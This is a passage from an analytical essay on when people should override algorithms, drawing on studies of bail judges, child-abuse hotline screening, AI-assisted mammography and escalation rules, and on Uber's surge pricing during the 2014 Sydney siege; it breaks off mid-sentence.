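Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, at the same release rate. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random would have done, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

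The algorithm was only slightly better than random selection. When it releases just over 80 per cent of defendants, their estimated misconduct rate is less than one percentage point lower than if they had been chosen at random. Yet the defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, above the 14.7 per cent estimated for all defendants. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that those they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent if released. This estimate is very rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7 per cent figure would change it by about six points. If it is even roughly right, choosing at random whom to jail would have prevented more misconduct.

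The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

They divided the 62 judges into two groups to see what the better ones did differently. The better group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so it was larger than the top tenth. Its members reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the rest raised it by 3.5 points. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

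Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate each group of judges, using only facts that the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used those facts in much the same way, and that the difference between them came from whatever else influenced their decisions.

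The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people despite the pretrial officer's warnings, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. They also set cash bail less often and more often imposed supervision or conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. Those conditions may prevent misconduct. If so, part of these judges' advantage came from how they handled people after release rather than from knowing whom to release.

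The bail study in effect gives judges the test that Meehl proposed for clinicians, and most of them fail it.

### Overrides that depend on the week

Some overrides were reactions to an earlier, unrelated case. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over their next four shifts, returning to normal by the end of them. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the better group showed no detectable change. The extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among released defendants hardly changed. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

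These are arbitrary overrides, because the same judge would have released the same person a week earlier. Like the random reversals of the email filter, they are usually right too rarely to break even. Inconsistency also spoils good information. A judge may know that untreated addiction raises the risk of a missed court date, but she will still rank defendants badly if the weight she gives it changes from one shift to the next. (Inconsistent corrections also mislead a machine that learns from them, as happens with some robots.)

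Public pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before competitive partisan elections, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

A court can check a judge's consistency without knowing any outcomes, by comparing the judge's decisions about similar defendants in different weeks. Consistent decisions can still be bad, as when a judge always jails people who don't have a telephone. But if the judge would have decided the same case differently in another week, the court can doubt the override without waiting to see what the defendant does.

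### Managers who hire against a test

Like courts, employers see only some outcomes, because they never learn how the applicants they turned away would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the test sorted applicants into three groups. The firms encouraged managers to use the results but let them hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer on average.

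A manager made an exception by, for example, hiring someone from the middle group when someone from the top group had applied. Hoffman and colleagues found that among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions made worse hires on average. This is a comparison between managers, so some individual exceptions may have been good. The study also measured success mainly by how long people stayed, which is only part of what an employer wants.

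Frequent exceptions were a bad sign among the hiring managers, but the number of overrides the judges made did not indicate how good those overrides were. This difference matters to anyone who monitors overrides.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives calls from teachers, doctors, neighbours and others who suspect somebody is mistreating a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For the remaining calls, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The screener has the caller's account and can look up the family in a county database of earlier child-welfare cases, arrests and contact with other public services.

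In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses these records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated both the risk that the child would have to leave home and the risk of another call to the hotline, and displayed the higher score. If the score for leaving home was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

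During the tool's first months, a fault caused it to read some family records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault created an accidental test of whether people follow a wrong score, which no agency could ethically have run on purpose.

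The screeners clearly used the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 per cent of all calls, but their rate for calls that merited the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They also used their own judgement. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' findings support those choices. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same range.

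Screeners often caught scores that understated the risk to a child, but they were less good at catching scores that overstated it. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those given that label by mistake. Lower down the scale, they treated families with overstated scores much like families with correct ones.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what working software would have displayed. If the tool counted four earlier neglect cases as zero, a screener could correct the error by opening the family's file. The study shows that people can catch a broken input when they have the original records, which is easier than outperforming a working algorithm, as the bail judges had to do. Some recalculated scores may also have been higher because an investigation had since added to the family's record, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think such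 changes mattered less than the false zeros.

They attribute the result partly to the screeners' access to the raw data and their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody has tested whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced, who lack that experience, would notice as much.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of the referrals to its child-protection system involve a Black child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child, and 6 points more likely when the two referrals had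 the same risk score.

The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change was among high-scoring families, for whom the tool made an investigation the default. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Racial gaps varied less between screeners too, so it mattered less which screener took the call. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, lead a research programme on such scores, so they have some stake in the result.

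De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, saw only slight changes in investigation rates by race. According to its abstract, posted on the website The Talking Machines, a later paper by their team also found that the tool had no effect on racial gaps, but that the gaps were much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. This last finding is compatible with Rittenhouse and colleagues' result, because the tool may have narrowed the gap in screeners' decisions while their overrides kept it smaller than the tool alone would have made it.

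### A trial that counted injuries

Neither Allegheny study could track the children's health. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did so in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers meet there each weekday morning to review new referrals, and must all agree on whether to investigate. The trial showed the teams a score from 1 to 20 for some families, chosen at random, and withheld it for the rest. The score summarised the family's history and did not take account of the new allegation. Workers knew this and could ignore the score. When it was available, they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of cases.

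The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills linked them to statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the group without it. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score, which just meets the standard (p = 0.046), and all six components were also lower.

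The teams chose better within each range of scores, without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often than before. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found an injury in about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without the score.

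The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together the family's history and could concentrate on what was new. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

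The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. For instance, a caller's clear allegation of sexual abuse must be investigated even if the child has no record. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigates the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. This is some evidence that the workers added something, but it is much weaker than the trial's evidence that the score helped them.

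In the Colorado trial, the same workers handled families with and without the score. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates if people change as they get used to a tool. The benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which is reassuring, but the estimates for each quarter are imprecise.

A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a similar outcome in a different way. Supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score for some of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. They did respond to high scores, placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and providing more services. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and racial gaps did not widen.

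However, later referrals are a doubtful measure of safety. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped them from later versions of its tool because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, 2024). In Colorado, the number of repeat referrals barely changed even though injuries fell.

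### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while the Colorado and Northampton trials compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. An algorithm can improve people's decisions even when their overrides make the results worse than the algorithm's alone, so the bail judges might have done even worse without their risk report. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The two together did best in only 16.

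The two groups also had different facts available. The Colorado teams knew the new allegation, which the algorithm did not have, and Allegheny's screeners could check a score against the original records. The bail judges relied mostly on a report full of the algorithm's own inputs, and usually decided before hearing anyone speak. But the best judges beat the algorithm with the same kind of report as their colleagues, so access to facts cannot fully explain the difference in results.

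It may help if the tool clearly leaves part of the judgment to the person. In McLaughlin and Spiess's online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different kinds of advice. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure, beating both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. The Colorado score was similar in that everyone knew it covered the family's past and that judging the new allegation was up to them.

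Feedback explains little of the contrast, because neither the screeners nor the judges got much. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what became of the families they had screened in or out. Bail judges seldom hear about a new arrest of someone they released, and the weaker judges overreacted when they heard about an arrest of someone another judge had released. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants went on to commit misconduct. This would help only partly, since a judge would still never find out that someone she had jailed would have been harmless if released.

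The time people have to decide could matter too. Bail hearings generally take less than five minutes, while about a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. But access to the score did not noticeably change the length of those discussions, and none of these studies varied the time allowed.

Consistency is a more promising explanation for the opposite results. A bail judge decides alone, so nobody can object when yesterday's murder case makes her harsher today. A Colorado worker has to convince the rest of the team, and an Allegheny screener who wants to close a flagged call has to convince a supervisor. Both arrangements should filter out some arbitrary overrides. But the direct evidence is thin. In Colorado, larger teams had somewhat fairer results on some measures but no detectable extra reduction in harm, and the county did not assign team sizes at random.

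Approval rules and official recommendations also affect who gets blamed for a mistake. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed how risky certain decisions were for judges. A judge who releases someone on official advice is partly protected from blame if the release goes wrong, whatever she thinks of the advice.

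### What else a judge may weigh

One objection to the bail study is that judges must weigh more than accuracy. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, or some extra misconduct to make decisions fairer between racial groups. By the study's measure, she would then appear unskilled even if she only had different priorities.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. (The method would suit sentencing less well, because judges may pursue several aims there.) They also tried other definitions of a good result. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and results were similar when they counted only arrests for violence. In case judges were deliberately favouring one group, they also analysed defendants separately by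 race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly than the algorithm did. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so greater fairness does not explain the other judges' lower accuracy.

These checks address most of the objection, but they cannot account for every motive a judge might have. Suppose a judge releases a father with a high risk score because nobody else can look after his children. If he then misses a court date, the study counts the release against the judge. The release would also count against her under the city's law, though another legislature might want judges to consider the children.

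In child protection, the job itself has conflicting aims. An investigation can save a child from injury, but it can also frighten the child and humiliate innocent parents. Hospital records cover only the injuries, so if a screener overrides a high score and spares a family a pointless visit, that benefit would not appear in the Colorado trial's main results.

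## Breast screening that sends doubtful scans to doctors

The child-protection teams in Colorado discussed every referral, whatever its score. An organisation with many cases and few experts may instead want software to pick out the cases that need a person. One way is to let the software decide cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to an expert. Breast screening is a good place to test this idea because radiologists read hundreds of scans a week, most with no sign of cancer, and many missed cancers are found within a couple of years.

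In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use software from the company Vara. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

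The software sorts scans into three groups. It tags scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it rates them as clear with high confidence, and this group made up 57 per cent of scans. It rates about 1.5 per cent as highly suspicious for cancer, but shows an alert only if the radiologist judges such a scan to be clear. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The remaining scans, just over 40 per cent, are the doubtful ones, which the radiologist reads as usual, without any mark from the software.

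Doctors looked at every scan in PRAIM, so the software directed their attention but made no decision alone. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net.

### What the German radiologists found

The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.7 in the control group. This was an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), and recalls did not rise.

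The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their assessments of 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader may have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

Radiologists also overrode the "normal" tag, recalling 1,905 women whose scans carried it. Twenty of those women had cancer, so there were about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. About 38 per cent of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with 1 per cent of the recalls made against a normal tag. Reading the 155,000 or so normal-tagged scans in the AI group at an average of 39 seconds each would take one radiologist nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours for each cancer found. The hours would double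 if two radiologists read every scan.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the software tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent relative to the control group, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher. A programme would want this kind of evidence before letting software decide a category of cases without human review, but the calculation was made after the event and can't include cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed.

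The choice of scans also complicates the main result. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer and switched to their old software for the others, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate share of suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the Vara group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of only about 8 per cent. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data so that the groups matched on who read the scans and whether the software tagged them normal. More than half of the reported gain depends on this correction. The correction held up in several checks, including one with a sham intervention that had almost no effect, but random assignment would have been more convincing. Some of the authors also work for Vara.

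Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM's first results covered too short a period to show whether the software prevented later cancers or mostly found harmless ones.

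The tag may also have made radiologists less careful, an instance of automation bias. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where neither reader used Vara's viewer. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the difference justifies further investigation but doesn't show that the tag made them less careful.

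### The Swedish trial and its risk score

Sweden's MASAI trial assigned women at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Software gave each examination in the AI group a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

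*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that reading work fell by 44 per cent and that detection was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a difference of 12 per cent, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the AI-supported method was no more than 20 per cent worse, but it did not show that the method was better. Screening caught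 a significantly larger share of cancers in the AI group, 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

This trial provides stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned participants randomly and followed them long enough to find many of the cancers that screening missed. However, the marks on the images may have helped as much as the allocation of readers, and the trial cannot separate their effects because it tested them together.

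### Risk and doubt

MASAI's software sent scans to a second reader because their risk scores were high, not because its confidence was low. Suppose software must answer "cancer" or "no cancer", and gives a scan a cancer probability of s. Its confidence in its answer is the larger of s and 1 − s. At a risk of 2 per cent, it has 98 per cent confidence in "no cancer", and at a risk of 97 per cent, it has 97 per cent confidence in "cancer". Its confidence is lowest at a risk of 50 per cent. A rule based on risk sends the 97 per cent scan to a second reader first, although one reading would be enough to recall the woman.

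Risk still works as a rough substitute for doubt in screening because cancer is rare there. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a system with the same kind of scale gave its top score to 92.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found and to 9.1 per cent of women with a negative result. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, only about 6 per cent of those with the top score have one. Most women with the top score are healthy but have unusual-looking scans, so a second opinion is useful. In a clinic where half the patients had cancer, a high score would leave less doubt.

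### When to hand over a case

The system has to decide whether to send a scan to a doctor before it has the doctor's reading, so it needs an estimate of how well doctors read such scans.

Let p be the machine's calibrated confidence that its answer is right, r the human error rate on the same kind of case, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. If the machine decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a person decides, it is rL + c. Escalation pays when the first is larger than the second:

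(1 − p)L > rL + c

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

p < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose radiologists err on 4 per cent of the relevant scans, and the cost of a review (c) is 1 per cent of the loss from an error (L). The confidence threshold is then 1 − 0.04 − 0.01, or 95 per cent. The machine should keep a scan on which it is 97 per cent confident and send a radiologist one on which it is 90 per cent confident. If the loss from an error becomes ten times as large while the cost of a review stays the same, c/L falls to 0.1 per cent and the threshold rises to 95.9 per cent.

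The threshold never rises above 96 per cent, the radiologists' accuracy, however high the stakes. High stakes can justify spending more on a review, but they do not by themselves justify giving the case to someone more likely to get it wrong. A hospital that sends every serious case to a doctor "to be safe" is assuming that r is lower than the machine's error rate, and should check that assumption.

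The doctors' error rate should be measured on the same kind of case, because scans that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If radiologists err on 15 per cent of the doubtful scans, the threshold for those scans drops to 84 per cent, and escalating a scan that the machine classifies with 90 per cent confidence makes the expected result worse. The doctors' average error rate over all scans would hide this, because most scans are easy.

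If people never made mistakes, r would be zero and the rule would reduce to p < 1 − c/L. This is Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in the decades after 1950 for machines that could decline to answer. Both versions treat all errors as equally bad. In screening, a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, so a programme should weight each type of error by its harm before comparing the machine with the doctor. Doctors recall women at risks far below 50 per cent, so the scans on which the right action is least certain also carry risks well below that level.

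### Confidence that is wrong

The rule depends on calibration, which means, for example, that the software should be right on 95 per cent of the scans to which it assigns 95 per cent confidence. Suppose it reports 98 per cent confidence on 1,000 scans but gets only 930 right. With the 95 per cent threshold, the hospital lets it decide all of them and accepts 70 errors. Radiologists would have made 40 errors, and the burden of their reviews would have been equivalent to another 10, so relying on the software's inflated confidence leaves the hospital worse off by the equivalent of 20 errors.

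A program can also be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing which scans to send to a doctor. In a population where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that gave every woman a 99.4 per cent chance of being healthy would be perfectly calibrated, but it would rank no scan as more doubtful than another. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) therefore treats calibration and the ability to rank cases by uncertainty as separate goals.

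The rule never escalates errors that the software makes with high confidence, such as the 20 cancers that German radiologists found in scans tagged normal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, so MASAI's rule would have sent the other 55 per cent to a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may have been invisible on the scan or not yet present, and more readers would not have found those.

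A hospital that had doctors read a random sample of the scans the machine cleared would find few confident errors. In PRAIM's AI group, doctors found about one cancer in every 7,700 scans tagged normal, so a 5 per cent sample of those 155,000 scans would turn up one cancer on average. Tracking interval cancers is a better check for errors this rare, although it takes years.

Calibration can also fail on cases unlike the software's training data, such as images from a different type of scanner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught 54 per cent of cancers and the first human reader caught 44 per cent, counting those that appeared over the following 39 months. When 12 sites then ran the system on 9,266 current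 cases, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration. A hospital that kept the original threshold would have sent the wrong number of scans to doctors.

A single confidence score does not show why the software's confidence is low. According to *CHASE* (2026), the cause could be ordinary error, unfamiliar data or missing evidence. These call for different responses. A doctor may recognise a breast implant that the software has rarely seen, but if the image is blurred, the doctor can't read it either and the woman needs another scan.

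### Training the hand-over

The threshold rule takes a finished model and adds a hand-over to it. A method known as learning to defer trains both together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "give this to the expert" as one more answer the system can choose. Each training example includes the case, the right answer and what the expert said. The system pays a penalty of

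−log P(right answer) − e × log P(hand over)

where P is the share of its total score that it gives to each option, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Handing over therefore earns credit only on cases like those the expert gets right. With ideal training, the score for each answer is proportional to its probability of being correct, and the score for handing over is proportional to the expert's. If the best answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the expert a 96 per cent chance, the system hands over. This is the escalation rule with free reviews, and the method can include a review cost as well.

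Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which cases fall into two groups and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. With joint training, the model can defer the larger group to the expert and be fitted mainly to the smaller one.

The method needs a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, and standard versions assume that the expert doesn't change. The learned hand-over becomes less accurate if the radiologist tires, improves or retires. It also becomes less accurate if the radiologist starts to see the machine's prediction, because that can change r.

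### Doctors who see the machine's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors with an AI prediction do at least as well as doctors without one. They studied 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. Every radiologist saw the chest X-rays, and the experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against those of five experienced chest specialists.

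The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average deviation from the standard, by 4 per cent.

The average combines two opposite effects. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Additional information should never make someone who weighs evidence correctly worse on average, because that person could ignore a useless prediction. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that account for the harm. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that fits their answers best, a prediction that ought to multiply the odds of disease by ten multiplies them by only about 1.8. They also committed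 correlation neglect, in effect counting what was on the X-ray twice. For example, an AI estimate of 30 per cent looks like a warning because it is higher than the usual rate of disease, but it may add nothing for a radiologist who has already noticed the shadow it is based on.

Correlation neglect made the radiologists worse, since underweighting the AI alone would only have reduced its benefit. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the same data, also finds that they gave the AI too little weight. Underweighting is the reverse of automation bias, so a warning against over-reliance would have been the wrong training for many of them.

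Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the work. For each X-ray, the AI's prediction determined whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should decide. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed one costs less than $100. As that cost grows, radiologists should take more of the cases, but their share levels off at 51 per cent. However high the cost, the AI should still decide the rest, as the escalation rule predicts, because involving a radiologist would not improve those decisions. Radiologists should decide most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

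PRAIM's software happens to follow much of this advice. It shows no prediction on doubtful scans, where Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions did harm, and it triggers the safety net only after the radiologist has reached a judgment. Radiologists can still infer something from a missing "normal" tag, but much less than they could from a probability.

Radiologists may weigh AI differently after using it for longer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. Patient mortality did not change. The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned when to trust the software, or because they checked it less carefully.

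### Two scores for the same applicant

An escalation rule also depends on which model an organisation uses, since two equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment on whether such arbitrary differences affect experts' decisions about people. A selective American university built two models that predicted admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Both gave scores from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants, usually those in the middle of the range. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random.

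When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary variation in scores from affecting their decisions. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1.1 points, which would mean a quarter more admissions. The experiment rules out a large effect, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to an applicant.

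The officers also considered essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. They may have weighed the score sensibly against these, or they may have largely ignored it and so lost the useful part of the score along with the arbitrary part. Admissions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show which happened.

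If the university had used a cutoff score to decide which applications officers read, the officers could not have corrected mistakes about applicants below it. For an applicant scored 4 by one model and 6 by the other, the number of years of old applications used to train the model would have determined whether an officer read the application.

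## Ride prices in emergencies, when the stakes lie outside the model

The escalation rules in breast screening are meant to catch cases where the software may have the wrong answer. Uber's prices during a hostage crisis in Sydney show that an algorithm can need overruling even when it does exactly what its designers intended, because the goal they set can leave out what matters most in an emergency.

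On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. As people hurried to leave, many opened Uber's app at once, and its pricing algorithm automatically raised fares. CNNMoney (2014) reported fares at four times the earlier price. *Uber in damage control after Sydney siege price hike* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that a trip to the airport, normally about A$60, cost up to A$185.

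Uber first defended the increase, posting on Twitter that higher fares would bring more drivers into the area. Within an hour of that first message, The Conversation reports, the company had backed down, apologised and offered refunds and free rides. Uber said in a statement published by The Next Web (2014) that it had capped prices as soon as it became aware of the situation, but eight days later Curran (2014) wrote in *An Apology*, "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." So somebody at Uber knew that fares had risen, and explained the increase before anyone reversed it. That person could override the algorithm, but judged the price by the algorithm's own goal of attracting more drivers.

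### What surge pricing is for

Surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when ride requests in an area exceed the available drivers. Uber explains in notes on a later agreement in Sydney that the higher price attracts drivers, while riders who are in no hurry can wait or travel another way. In Houston in 2017, the multiplier could differ between hexagonal zones about 400 metres across and change every two minutes, according to a draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020).

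Without surge pricing, a scarce ride goes to whoever happens to be near a free driver. The nearest free driver is also often far away, so drivers waste time on the way to pickups. The published version of the paper, Castillo (2025), estimates the effects of surge pricing in ordinary weeks compared with a uniform price. Riders gain 3.57 per cent of gross revenue, or about 71 cents on a $20 fare. Drivers lose 0.98 per cent and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50 per cent, but the total effect is a gain of 2.15 per cent. Riders at every income level benefit.

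The algorithm did the same job during the siege, with no fault like the one that turned family records into zeros in Allegheny County. It was missing a goal, rather than context like the broken leg in Meehl's example, where a new fact changes the prediction. With information about the gunman, it would have predicted even more demand and might have raised fares sooner.

The most serious omission was public safety, since a person who cannot pay A$185 may stay near the gunman. Surge pricing gives rides to those who will pay most. Willingness to pay is a reasonable guide to urgency on a Saturday night, but in an evacuation it depends too much on who has money. The algorithm also did not account for whether the public would see the price as legitimate. Critics accused Uber of "siege pricing", and the damage to its reputation could outlast the benefit of one morning's revenue. Regulators might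 respond too, as New York's attorney general already had. A check of the algorithm's accuracy would not reveal these problems, because every fare followed correctly from supply and demand.

### The New York cap

Five months before the siege, Uber had agreed to limit emergency prices in New York. State law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during abnormal market disruptions. The July 2014 agreement requires Uber to keep its prices during such disruptions within the range of the previous 60 days (Virtanen, *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*), excluding the three highest prices charged on different days (Mondaq, *State AGs In The News*, 2014).

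To work out the cap, take the highest multiplier on each of the last 60 days and sort them from largest to smallest:

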